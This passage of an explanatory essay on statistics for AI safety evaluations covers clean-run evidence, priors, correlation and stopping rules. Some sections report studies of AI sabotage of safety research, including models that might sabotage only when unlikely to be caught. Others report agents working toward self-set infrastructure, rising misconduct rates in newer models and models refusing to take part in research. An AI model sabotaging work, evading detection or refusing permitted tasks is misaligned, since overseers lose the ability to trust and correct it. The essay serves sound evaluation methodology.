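| How probable was a clean result? | 59.4% if the rate is 0.1%; 0.5% if it is 1% | An assumed harm rate |
| How far should it move belief? | The odds of 0.1% against 0.05% fall by about a quarter | Two hypotheses to compare |

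The 59.4% is the chance that a model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability. This calculation takes the 0.1% rate as given, so the result is not the probability that the model's harm rate is 0.1%.

A pass can be informative even when it was likely, because how much we learn from it depends on how often a safer model would pass. But a model with a 0.1% harm rate passes 59.4% of the time and one with a 0.05% rate passes 77.1% of the time, so a pass does little to distinguish them.

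### Kaur's likelihood ratio

Kaur makes this comparison the basis of a general analysis. One hypothesis is that the model has an elevated harm rate, p. The other is that it has an acceptable rate, rp, where r is between 0 and 1. Most of the worked results use r = 0.5, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the posterior odds. With 520 prompts and p = 0.1%, the ratio is 0.594/0.771, or 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 43.5%. With p = 1%, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability would fall to 6.8%.

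To find how many prompts a given update needs, let τ be the target ratio, such as 0.1 for a tenfold reduction in the odds, and solve for n:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

The required number is roughly proportional to 1/p, so harm that is a hundred times rarer takes about a hundred times as many prompts. Kaur gives these sample sizes for r = 0.5:

| What a clean result should achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
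|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance of passing at rate p below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Reduce the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Reduce the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench has enough prompts for a tenfold update at a harm rate of 1%, but a tenfold update at 0.01% would take almost 90 times as many. The size of the update needed depends on the decision.

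The same formula gives a harm rate below which no feasible benchmark is large enough. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that evaluators could feasibly run. At r = 0.5, a test of that size with no harmful outputs can't halve the odds of elevated risk if p is below about 0.0014%, and can't cut them tenfold if p is below about 0.0046%. The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. If automated generation and grading made a million independent trials affordable, both thresholds would drop by a factor of ten. Whether p falls below a threshold also depends on the scoring rule, since a judge that counts borderline responses as harmful raises the measured rate.

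The table covers claims about a single model. Showing that a new model fails half as often as an old one is harder, because evaluators have to estimate both rates. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model, using a one-sided 5% test. With 520 prompts per model, the chance of detecting it is 22.6%.

The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Its origin matters less than it would for an experiment, because the argument is elementary algebra that anyone can check. The two formulas reproduce every entry in the table. Kaur claims no new mathematics and acknowledges that the harm rates are assumed and that few published measurements support them.

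### A clean result against one harmful output

Kaur also asks whether a clean result or a single harmful output carries more evidence. For one harmful output in n trials, the likelihood ratio is

(1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹

At 520 prompts, p = 0.1% and r = 0.5, this is 1.54. One harmful output therefore raises the odds of elevated risk by 54%, whereas a clean result divides them by 1.3. At higher rates the order reverses. The two results carry equal evidence at approximately

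p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

which is 0.133% for 520 prompts. Above that rate the clean result is the stronger evidence, and at 1% Kaur puts its weight at 1.4 times that of the single harm, measured on a logarithmic scale.

This supports clean results less than it may seem to, because the comparison ignores which hypothesis each result favours. The table shows likelihood ratios for both results with 520 prompts, where a value below 1 favours the safer hypothesis.

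| Elevated rate p | Acceptable rate p/2 | No harmful outputs | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.073 | 0.146 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

When p is 1%, one harmful output also favours the safer hypothesis, by a factor of almost seven. A model with a 1% harm rate would produce 5.2 harmful outputs on average, and one with a 0.5% rate would produce 2.6, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate. Kaur states that this happens at any p above twice the crossing rate, which is about 0.27% here. A clean result therefore outweighs a harmful output that favours the higher rate only when p is in the narrow range between 0.133% and 0.27%.

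If evaluators reproduce a harmful output, they have also shown that the model is capable of producing it, whereas no number of refusals can show that it is incapable. Kaur warns against putting these two kinds of evidence on one scale. A harmful output can look about eighteen times as strong as a clean result if its ratio for capability is compared with the clean result's ratio for rates, but the two ratios concern different questions.

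### Changing the hypotheses

All these results depend on r. Suppose evaluators want a tenfold update against a harm rate of 1%. The number of prompts they need depends on what they compare it with:

| Acceptable rate | r | Prompts for a tenfold update against 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 255 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 458 |
| 0.9% | 0.9 | 2,281 |

Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.9% takes about ten times as many prompts as distinguishing it from zero. The figure of 458 prompts therefore depends on the comparison with zero as well as on the 1% rate.

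Kaur's pessimism about rare harm holds up better. For a fixed p, the likelihood ratio is lowest when the acceptable rate r is zero, because a perfectly safe model always passes. The ratio is then (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that the elevated-risk model passes. With 520 prompts and a p of 0.1%, this is 0.594, so a clean result can reduce the odds of elevated risk by a factor of at most 1.7, whatever r is. The rate below which no feasible benchmark can halve those odds can also fall only by half, from 0.0014% to 0.0007%.

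The two exact rates are a bigger problem. Nobody believes that a model's harm rate must be either 0.1% or 0.05%. A developer is more likely to ask whether it is above or below 0.1%. Suppose the acceptable hypothesis spreads its probability evenly between 0% and 0.1%, and the elevated one spreads it evenly between 0.1% and 1%. The chance of a clean result is then the average of (1 − θ)⁵²⁰ over each range:

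acceptable: (1 − 0.999⁵²¹) / (521 × 0.001) ≈ 0.780

elevated: (0.999⁵²¹ − 0.99⁵²¹) / (521 × 0.009) ≈ 0.125

The likelihood ratio is 0.16, so the same clean result now divides the odds of elevated risk by about 6, compared with 1.3 in Kaur's version. Most rates in the elevated range are well above 0.1%, and 520 prompts with no harmful outputs are good evidence against those rates.

Extending the elevated range to 100% makes the reduction in the odds almost 700-fold. But if the prior is uniform over all rates, the odds that the rate is above 0.1% start at 999 to 1, so even after this reduction, the probability that it is above 0.1% is still 59%.

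Kaur is right that an AdvBench run with no harmful outputs does little to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. It can provide much stronger evidence about whether the rate is above or below 0.1%, but how much stronger depends on how plausible the higher rates were before the test.

### From single trials to a campaign

A low limit for one attempt may not be reassuring if an agent can make many attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study dangerous tasks with several milestones, such as the steps an agent would need to take to set up its own infrastructure. Evaluators often start the agent at each milestone separately because complete successes are too rare to count.

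In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If it had an 8.8% chance of success at every milestone, it would fail all 40 attempts 2.5% of the time, so at 97.5% confidence this record can't exclude such an agent. How dangerous that agent would be depends on what it loses when it fails:

- If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts by a simple formula, or 185 by a more exact computation.
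- If it keeps its progress, it needs any four successes. Its chance of finishing is 0.8% within ten attempts and 1.2% within eleven.

The same 40 failures therefore support a 1% limit for 169 attempts or for only ten. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues must also assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the evaluators' prepared starting points, an assumption the test doesn't check.

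What counts as a trial can also be unclear in a real evaluation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in simulated AI companies. They found no confirmed instances. A language model judge flagged some runs, but people who reviewed a subset of these found only false positives.

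Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in the research. A model that refuses a task has little opportunity to sabotage it. If a model refused half of 520 independent runs and sabotaged none, the upper limit on its sabotage rate would be 0.57% across all runs, but 1.1% across the runs in which it did the work. Souly and colleagues describe their findings on the pre-release Opus 4.5 as initial evidence against a propensity that could lead to sabotage. They caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident of not being caught, and such a model could pass any number of these runs.

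## Where does the prior come from, and what if evaluators disagree about it?

When a test finds no harmful outputs, the data rule out high harm rates but do little to distinguish between low ones, so the prior strongly influences the posterior. For 520 clean AdvBench trials, which we again treat as independent, three defensible priors give 95% upper limits that differ by a factor of almost three.

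### Three priors for one clean result

| Prior | Chance before testing that the rate is below 0.1% | Chance of a clean result in 520 trials | 95% upper limit after a clean result | Chance after it that the rate is above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.57% | 59% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.37% | 31% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 63% | 66% | 0.20% | 22% |

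The uniform prior, which Bowyer and colleagues use as their default, is a strong claim about rare harms, even though it sounds like an admission of ignorance. An evaluator with this prior is 99% sure, before testing, that the model will comply with more than 1% of harmful requests, and expects 260 harmful outputs from 520 requests. Few evaluators would believe this about a model trained to refuse.

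Jeffreys' prior comes from a rule that gives equivalent answers whether the analyst works with the rate or with another scale, such as log-odds. Compared with the uniform prior, it puts extra weight near 0% and 100%. When an evaluation finds no harm, the data eliminate the extra weight near 100% but leave the extra weight near 0%, so the posterior concentrates closer to zero than under the uniform prior.

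Beta(1, 999) has a mean of 0.1% and is equivalent to a uniform prior plus 998 hypothetical clean trials. The prior's upper limit is already 0.30% before the test, and the 520 real trials only lower it to 0.20%.

This third prior looks the most opinionated, but an evaluator can also arrive at it by professing ignorance. Suppose she has no idea how likely a campaign of 999 independent attempts is to produce at least one harmful output, and therefore spreads her probability evenly over that chance, 1 − (1 − θ)⁹⁹⁹. The chance that the rate θ for a single attempt is below x is then

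P(θ ≤ x) = 1 − (1 − x)⁹⁹⁹

which is exactly the Beta(1, 999) distribution. One evaluator can claim to know nothing about single responses and another can claim to know nothing about campaigns, and their upper limits will differ by a factor of three.

A prior that adds very little to the counts doesn't solve the problem either. Beta(0.01, 0.01) adds only a hundredth of an outcome to each count, yet its upper limit after the same clean result is about 0.0006%. Nearly half of the prior's probability lies extremely close to zero, and a clean result removes most of the rest.

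More clean trials only partly resolve the disagreement between priors. After 5,200 clean trials, the upper limits are 0.058% for the uniform prior, 0.037% for Jeffreys' and 0.048% for Beta(1, 999). The 998 imaginary trials in Beta(1, 999) have lost most of their effect. But the uniform limit is still about 1.6 times the Jeffreys limit, as it was after 520 trials, and this ratio will stay about the same until the model produces a harmful output.

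### A prior from an earlier model

The most natural source of a better prior is the record of the previous model. Suppose it produced k₀ harmful outputs in n₀ trials on comparable prompts. Analysts can give the old data a weight δ between 0 and 1, which statisticians call a power prior:

Beta(1 + δk₀, 1 + δ(n₀ − k₀))

An old trial counts as much as a new one at δ = 1, while δ = 0 ignores the old data and returns the analyst to the uniform prior. If the old model produced 5 harmful outputs in 5,000 trials and the new model produced none in 520, the upper limit on the new model's harm rate is 0.57% at δ = 0, 0.38% at δ = 0.1 and 0.19% at δ = 1.

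The right δ depends on how similar the two models are, and there is reason to keep it low. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification, with AI systems, which keep changing through fine-tuning, retraining and new access to tools. A third party may also update the underlying model, and the system's owner may have no control over this.

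Newer models can also behave worse than their predecessors. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The misconduct rate fell in five families and rose in four. The largest increase was from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, so an analyst who assumed the new Grok would resemble the old one would have been badly wrong. The GPT model's rate rose by 14.9 percentage points. Only the Grok and GPT increases had 95% intervals that excluded zero, so the nine comparisons don't show that newer models usually behave worse.

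Records from other developers' models are an even less reliable guide. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, the share of runs that failed a safety criterion ranged from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a factor of 2.6. The choice of model accounted for 75.5% of the variation between configurations. The harness, which is the software that runs the model as an agent, accounted for only 4.7%. On this evidence, results for the same model in a different harness should get a much higher δ than results for a different model. These failures were common, and rare harms may vary between models by a far larger factor.

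*CENTRY* (2026) instead proposes priors that describe the expected safety of a system's datasets, hardware and models before deployment, then refines them through Bayesian updating as the system runs. This would let evaluators use what they know about what went into a new model, but they would still need to justify turning facts about a dataset into a probability distribution.

### When the old record and the new results conflict

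Suppose the new model's true harm rate is 1%, ten times the old model's, and it produces 5 harmful outputs in 520 trials. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval from the new results alone is about 0.42% to 2.2%. With the old data included at full weight, the posterior mean is 0.20% and the upper limit is 0.31%, which is below that entire interval. The 5,000 old trials mostly determine this result, although only the 520 new ones tested the new model.

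Analysts can detect such a conflict by calculating how probable the new results were under the prior. Here, the chance of five or more harmful outputs in 520 was about one in 800. A probability that low suggests that the two models differ, so the analyst should reduce δ or drop the old data. With δ = 0.1, the upper limit would have been 1.1%.

It is better to plan for a conflict between the prior and the data before seeing the results. An analyst can put 80% of the prior probability on the old model's distribution and 20% on a broad alternative, such as Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%. The results then shift the weight between them. After 5 harmful outputs in 520, the old model's share falls from 80% to 6% and the estimated rate is 0.92%. If there are no harmful outputs, including the alternative raises the upper limit only from 0.19% to 0.20%.

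The alternative prior needs to be chosen with some care. If the analyst uses the uniform prior for the other 20%, the old model's share falls only to 68%, because five harmful outputs in 520 are also improbable under the uniform prior, which has an expected count of 260.

Neither method gives much protection in the most important case here, when a more harmful successor passes every trial. A successor with a harm rate of 0.3%, three times the old one, would pass all 520 trials in about a fifth of evaluations. Because that result would agree with the old record, the conflict check would find nothing, and the full-weight upper limit of 0.19% would be too low.

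### Checking what a prior implies

A prior predictive check uses the same calculation before any results exist. The analyst repeatedly draws a harm rate from the prior and simulates an evaluation at that rate. Then people who know the subject judge whether the simulated results look plausible.

Under the uniform prior, every count from 0 to 520 has probability 1/521, so a model is as likely to comply with 400 of the requests as with 4. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject the uniform prior, even before choosing a replacement. Under Beta(1, 999), the model complies with none of the requests in about two thirds of the simulated evaluations, and the expected count is about 0.5. That may be reasonable for an ordinary refusal test on a well-studied model but too optimistic for a test with new jailbreaks.

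The check shows what a prior implies, but someone still has to decide whether those implications are believable. Several priors will usually be plausible, so analysts should then do a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with each plausible prior and comparing the conclusions. For example, after 520 clean trials, all three priors in the first table support a limit below 1%, but none supports a limit of 0.1%. The choice among them changes the conclusion only if the developer's required limit is between 0.20% and 0.57%.

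We can also work backwards from the desired conclusion. To get an upper limit of 0.1% after 520 clean trials, an analyst using a Beta(1, m) prior needs m to be at least 2,475. That prior is equivalent to a uniform prior plus 2,474 imaginary clean trials, almost five times the number of real ones. A claim that AdvBench shows a harm rate below 0.1% therefore depends mainly on the justification for those imaginary trials.

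### The worst case that a partial belief allows

A full prior assigns a probability to every range of harm rates, and nobody has evidence for all of those probabilities. In conservative Bayesian inference, the evaluator states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the most pessimistic conclusion that any of these priors gives. Software reliability researchers introduced the idea in 2011 and have applied it to nuclear protection systems and autonomous vehicles.

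Suppose an evaluator's only prior belief about the harm rate is that it has a c = 50% chance of being at or below an ambitious target of ε = 0.01%. She wants to know how confident she can be, after n trials without harm, in claiming that the rate is at most b = 0.1%.

Every prior consistent with her belief places probability c somewhere between 0 and ε, and 1 − c somewhere above ε. The worst case moves each part to the place where it does the most damage:

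- The favourable part goes to ε itself. All the rates up to ε satisfy the claim, but a clean result is least probable at ε, so the test supports this part as little as possible.
- The rest goes just above b. Probability between ε and b would count in favour of the claim, so the worst case has none there. Among the rates above b, the lowest one makes a clean result most probable.

Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence she can have in the claim:

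confidence = c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ]

After 520 clean trials, this is

0.5 × 0.949 / (0.5 × 0.949 + 0.5 × 0.594) ≈ 61%

and after 5,200 it is about 99%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, state the general theorem, which has the same two-point solution.

The evaluator did not specify the shape of her prior, which makes a large difference. If she had spread the first 50% evenly between 0 and 0.01% and the other 50% evenly between 0.01% and 100%, she would have been 99.9% confident after only 520 clean trials. That prior fits her stated belief just as well. Most of the difference from the worst case comes from the second 50%. The even spread puts nearly all of it on high rates that 520 clean trials easily rule out, while the worst case puts it all on a rate that those trials give little evidence against.

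The result is also sensitive to c:

| Prior chance that the rate is at most 0.01% | Confidence in at most 0.1% after 520 clean trials | After 5,200 | Clean trials needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 92% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 61% | 99% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 93% | 99.9% | 830 |

The target must be stricter than the claim. If the evaluator's only prior belief is a 50% chance that the rate is at most 0.1%, both parts of the worst-case prior are at 0.1%. Clean results are then equally probable under each part, so her confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% stays at 50% however many trials she runs.

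For ordinary safety-critical software, the prior belief about the target can draw on formal analysis of the code, the quality of the development process and the record of similar systems. Evaluators of a language model will probably have to rely mostly on the record of similar systems, despite its difficulties. Conservative Bayesian inference leaves them less prior belief to justify, but the result still depends heavily on the number they have to supply.

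### When clean results lower confidence

The calculation assumed independent trials. Salako and Zhao consider an evaluator who is almost sure of this but allows a small chance that it is wrong. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that a trial fails if the previous one did. The trials are independent when these are equal, but when the second is higher, failures come in runs, and so do successes. If the second is 1, every result matches the first, so a system with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 99.9% chance of passing any number of trials.

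Suppose our evaluator keeps her 50% belief and adds a 5% chance, φ, that the results are positively correlated. The worst case places this 5% on a system with a rate just above b and perfectly correlated results. If she rules out negative correlation, their theorem gives

confidence = c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ(1 − b)]

| Clean trials | Confidence if independence is certain | Confidence with a 5% chance of positive correlation |
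|---|---|---|
| 520 | 61% | 60% |
| 5,200 | 99% | 85% |
| 52,000 | almost 100% | 5% |

With the 5% doubt, her confidence that the model has met its target peaks at about 85% after some 4,400 clean trials, then declines, falling below her initial 50% after about 23,000. It declines because a very long clean record is better evidence that something is wrong with the test than that the model has met its target. In 52,000 trials, an independent system with a harm rate of 0.01% would produce about five harmful outputs on average and would have only about a 1 in 180 chance of producing none, while the perfectly correlated system would almost certainly produce none.

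Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may be unrepresentatively easy or that the scoring may miss failures. More trials of the same kind can't rule out either problem, so the evaluator needs a different kind of evidence.

Salako and Zhao (2022) show the same rise and fall in a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, for three assessors with complete Beta priors. All three expect a failure rate of 0.01% on average, but the probability they give that the rate is no higher than that ranges from 60% to 83%. Each allows a 5% chance of positive correlation between test results and a 5% chance of negative correlation. Their conservative confidence at first stays close to what it would be under independence, then peaks and falls towards zero. It stays close longest for the assessor who was most confident at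 the start. Doubts about negative correlation make almost no difference, because a long clean run is evidence against results that tend to alternate.

Confidence falls to zero only if a perfect system is ruled out. If the favourable 50% can be placed at a harm rate of exactly zero, a clean record never counts against it, and confidence in our example would keep rising towards 91%. Salako and Zhao consider this possibility for simple nuclear protection software, which may contain no faults. They don't extend it to software that relies on machine learning, and a zero rate is hard to justify for a language model that samples its outputs at random.

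A few failures can even help. If a test has produced both failures and successes, its results can't be perfectly correlated, which rules out the most pessimistic explanation. With one early failure and then a long enough run without failures, confidence can approach 100%, though each further failure greatly increases the number of trials needed. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor's prior confidence in positive correlation is at least as high as her confidence in the target, her worst-case confidence stays at zero however much she tests.

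Assuming independence is sometimes harmless or even cautious. In the table, it changes the answer by less than two percentage points at 520 trials. Salako and Zhao also report that a strong belief in independence can be more conservative early in testing but becomes less conservative as successes accumulate. They describe a system that can't be perfect and passes 100,000 tests, where allowing a 0.35% chance of positive correlation raises the 99% upper bound on the failure rate from 0.0047% to 10%. They recommend checking the effect case by case.

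Their model links each result to the one before it, which suits a reactor or a vehicle better than a set of prompts in arbitrary order. The beta-binomial model is more realistic for prompts that come in families. But both models have the same extreme case, a benchmark that is one large cluster with ρ = 1, where 520 clean results carry no more information than one.

### A worst case for each claim

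An evaluator may care less about the harm rate than about whether the next batch of requests will be free of harm. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next m trials are clean after k clean ones is

(k + 1) / (k + m + 1)

With a uniform prior, there is a 99% chance after 4,602 clean trials that the next 46 will also be clean. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, test how much this figure depends on the shape of the prior. They keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and find the worst prior that matches them.

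The same 99% then takes between 39,294 and 46,861 clean trials, depending on where they draw the boundaries. Two other claims, about the next 500 and the next 1,000 trials, also need 4,602 clean trials under the uniform prior, but now take between 41,140 and 51,882. The uniform prior is extremely pessimistic about low failure rates, yet here it still requires only about a tenth as many clean trials as the worst case.

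A uniform prior puts most of its probability on high rates, which a few thousand clean trials rule out. In the case that needs 46,861 trials, the worst-case prior puts nearly all of its probability on a rate of about 0.024%, which is low enough that a long test could find no harm but high enough to cause harm afterwards. Such priors represent the least favourable reading of the evidence that the assessor's beliefs permit. Nobody would believe in this one, and Salako and Muhammad say that these priors don't represent the assessor's actual beliefs.

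The least favourable prior also depends on the claim, so the prior that is worst for predicting the next 46 trials may not be worst for bounding the harm rate. Salako and Muhammad therefore describe the conservatism as "relative, not absolute". They distinguish it from robust Bayesian analysis, in which the analyst reports both the lowest and the highest conclusions and uses the gap to judge how much the prior matters. For our evaluator with the 50% belief, the probability of the claim after 520 clean trials ranges from 61% to 100%. The upper end is 100% because the other half of her prior probability could also lie between 0.01% and 0.1%, where it would support the claim. The width of that range shows that her stated belief and the data don't settle the question.

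The guarantee applies only to the data the analyst enters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor in an autonomous vehicle that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. Some logs record which kind of failure happened, while others record only that the monitor failed.

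If there are no failures, an assessor needs the same number of clean classifications whether or not the log records failure types. After one failure, the required numbers differ greatly. In one example, an assessor has reached 95% confidence after about 900 billion clean classifications when the monitor fails once. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and who assumes that neither type can be arbitrarily rare, needs about 10 trillion more clean classifications to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores the types. Without the assumption about rarity, no finite number is enough for the assessor who knows the type.

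That last result comes from a particular hostile prior. If a good monitor might practically never intervene needlessly, a single needless intervention is almost conclusive evidence that a monitor isn't good. The figures come from hypothetical scenarios with illustrative targets, and I don't expect the factor of a thousand to carry over to other systems.

The same thing could happen with harm rates. A log that uses only the label "harmful" combines, for example, rude replies with instructions for a weapon. An analysis of the combined count can look conservative and still be more optimistic than one that separates the types of harm. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the worst case for every possible split and reporting the lowest. They add that their results apply only between significant software updates, which could be a short period for a frequently updated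 model.

### Who chooses the prior

One objection is that priors are arbitrary. Two competent evaluators with different priors can report limits of 0.57% and 0.20% from the same 520 clean trials, and neither can calculate which prior was right. Frequentists avoid this disagreement by not assigning a probability to the harm rate. Everyone who accepts the trial model gets the same 0.57% limit from the frequentist formula.

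Some Bayesians reply that a prior is an assumption to test like any other. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) defends the practical use of Bayesian inference but rejects much of its standard philosophy, and stresses model checking and the frequency properties of Bayesian methods. On this view, a prior that implies absurd results is a bad model no matter who believes it. This is a strong argument against the uniform prior for rare harms, but it is less useful for choosing between Jeffreys' prior and Beta(1, 999) after a test that finds no harms, since the data hardly distinguish them.

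Evaluators can also make their judgements more systematic. The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad describes formal methods in which experts consider possible test results and say how much each would surprise them, given the other evidence. American nuclear risk assessments have used such methods where experiments were lacking. The methods are meant to make judgements transparent, reproducible and less biased, not to recover a uniquely correct prior. In earlier work, Salako and Zhao call eliciting priors an open problem.

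A more practical objection is that a developer who wants to launch a model has an incentive to choose a favourable prior. With a Beta(1, 2475) prior, 520 clean trials give a limit of 0.1%, and a reader who sees only the limit might think that the test alone established it.

The usual reply is that readers can audit a declared prior. Anyone who reads "Beta(1, 2475)" can work out that it adds 2,474 clean trials, ask where they came from, and repeat the calculation with a different prior. I find this convincing only if the developer declares the prior before the test. A developer who waits for the results can try several priors and publish the most convenient one, and readers can't tell from that prior which others the developer tried.

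Frequentist analysts make choices that matter as much and are often harder to see. If the 520 prompts come in 52 families whose members always give the same result, the frequentist upper limit is 5.6% instead of 0.57%. This one decision about what counts as a trial changes the limit tenfold, compared with the threefold difference between the priors in the first table. A developer can make the decision simply by not mentioning the families. Bayesians have to make it too, so both kinds of analyst should declare such choices, and the comparison doesn't excuse a favourable prior.

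Evaluators who disagree can still work out in advance how much testing they would need to reach agreement. Suppose a developer gives a 90% chance that the harm rate is at most 0.01% and a regulator gives 10%. After 520 clean trials, their worst-case confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% is 93% and 15% respectively, so they still disagree. If they agree on a standard of 95%, the developer reaches it after 830 clean trials and the regulator after 5,710, so they can plan for the larger number. This works only if both accept that the trials are independent. A regulator who gave a 50% chance that the rate is at most 0.01%, but had a 5% doubt about independence, would never get past 85% confidence, however many clean trials there were.

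## Does it matter how testers search and when they stop?

Evaluators don't always stick to a number of trials set in advance. They may stop when they find something harmful, add trials when a result is borderline, or aim later prompts at weaknesses that earlier ones exposed. In frequentist statistics, the error bar depends on the plan for choosing prompts and stopping as well as on the results, because the sampling distribution covers every result the evaluation could have produced.

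### The first harmful output on trial 300

Suppose that the trials are independent, the first harmful output comes on trial 300, and testing ends there. One team might have fixed 300 trials in advance, while another might have planned to continue until the first harmful output. The 95% upper limit is the harm rate at which a result at least this favourable has a probability of 5%. The two plans disagree about which results those are:

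300 trials fixed: (1 − θ)³⁰⁰ + 300θ(1 − θ)²⁹⁹ = 0.05, so θ ≈ 1.57%

stop at the first harm: (1 − θ)²⁹⁹ = 0.05, so θ ≈ 1.00%

The limit depends partly on results that didn't occur, such as a run whose only harmful output came on trial 40. If the testers had fixed 300 trials in advance, that run would have ended with one harmful output in 300, which is as good as the actual result, so it counts towards the limit. If they had planned to stop at the first harmful output, it would have ended at trial 40, which is much worse, so it doesn't count. A regulator who required a limit below 1.2% would reject the model under the first plan and approve it under the second, on the same 300 outputs.

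With a uniform prior, both plans give the same posterior, Beta(2, 300), with an upper limit of 1.57%. The likelihood is 300θ(1 − θ)²⁹⁹ for the fixed plan and θ(1 − θ)²⁹⁹ for the other, and normalizing the posterior cancels the factor of 300.

Some Bayesian methods depend on the sampling plan. Jeffreys' rule derives the prior from the plan, giving Beta(0.5, 0.5) for a fixed number of trials but a different prior for testing that stops at the first harm. The upper limits are about 1.30% and 1.00%, respectively.

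Stopping rules can bias the estimate too. If testing always stops at the first harmful output, and the harm rate is estimated as one divided by the number of trials, the estimate averages about 4.7% when the true rate is 1%. This is because a harmful output in the first few trials produces a very high estimate.

### The likelihood principle and its price

The likelihood principle holds that two results with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence about the harm rate. Its supporters point out that the model produced the same outputs either way, and a tester's plan can't have changed them. The plan may also be vague, and perhaps nobody can say what the first team would have done if something alarming had appeared on trial 40.

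Frequentists reply that anyone who ignores the plan gives up control of error rates. Ignoring it causes no problem in the example above. If a team always stops at the first harm but reports the fixed-plan limit, that limit has about 99% coverage at a true rate of 1%. But testers do lose control of error rates when they stop because the limit looks good.

Suppose a developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a model's harm rate is below 1%. A test with 299 trials and no harmful outputs is enough. If one output is harmful, the developer extends the test to 473 trials, and keeps extending it if more harmful outputs appear. Each row below would be a valid 95% test if the developer had fixed its size in advance.

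| The model passes with | Chance that a model with a 1% harm rate has passed by then |
|---|---|
| 0 harmful outputs in 299 | 5.0% |
| 1 in 473 | 7.6% |
| 2 in 628 | 9.3% |
| 3 in 773 | 10.7% |

With unlimited trials, a model with a harm rate of exactly 1% would be certain to pass eventually. A reader who sees only "2 in 628" can't tell whether the developer planned 628 trials or extended the test to 628 after failing twice.

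A Bayesian with a uniform prior who stops when the posterior upper limit reaches 1% would stop at almost the same points and also pass this model about 11% of the time within four attempts. Bayesians reply that the posterior probability is still correct. If the true rates are distributed like the prior, at least 95% of the models that pass have a rate below 1%, whatever the stopping rule. But that 95% is another average over the prior, so an institute whose models mostly had rates just above 1% would approve too many.

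### Intervals that allow constant monitoring

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true rate. Evaluators can therefore look at the results as often as they like and stop for any reason. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea back at least to 1967. One version, due to the statistician Herbert Robbins, works well for rare harms:

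1. Before testing, choose a weight function π(θ), which has the same form as a prior.
2. After n trials with k harmful outputs, calculate the average likelihood under those weights, q = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ π(θ) dθ.
3. Keep every rate θ whose own likelihood, θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, is at least 5% of q.

At the true rate, the ratio of q to the likelihood behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and plays a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The procedure drops the true rate only if the ratio exceeds 20, so the chance that it ever drops the true rate is at most 5%.

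Step 3 amounts to keeping the rates whose posterior density is at least 5% of their prior density. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) shows that comparing posterior with prior in this way turns a Bayesian model into a confidence sequence, which is still frequentist. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) calls the prior a "working" prior to make clear that nobody has to believe it.

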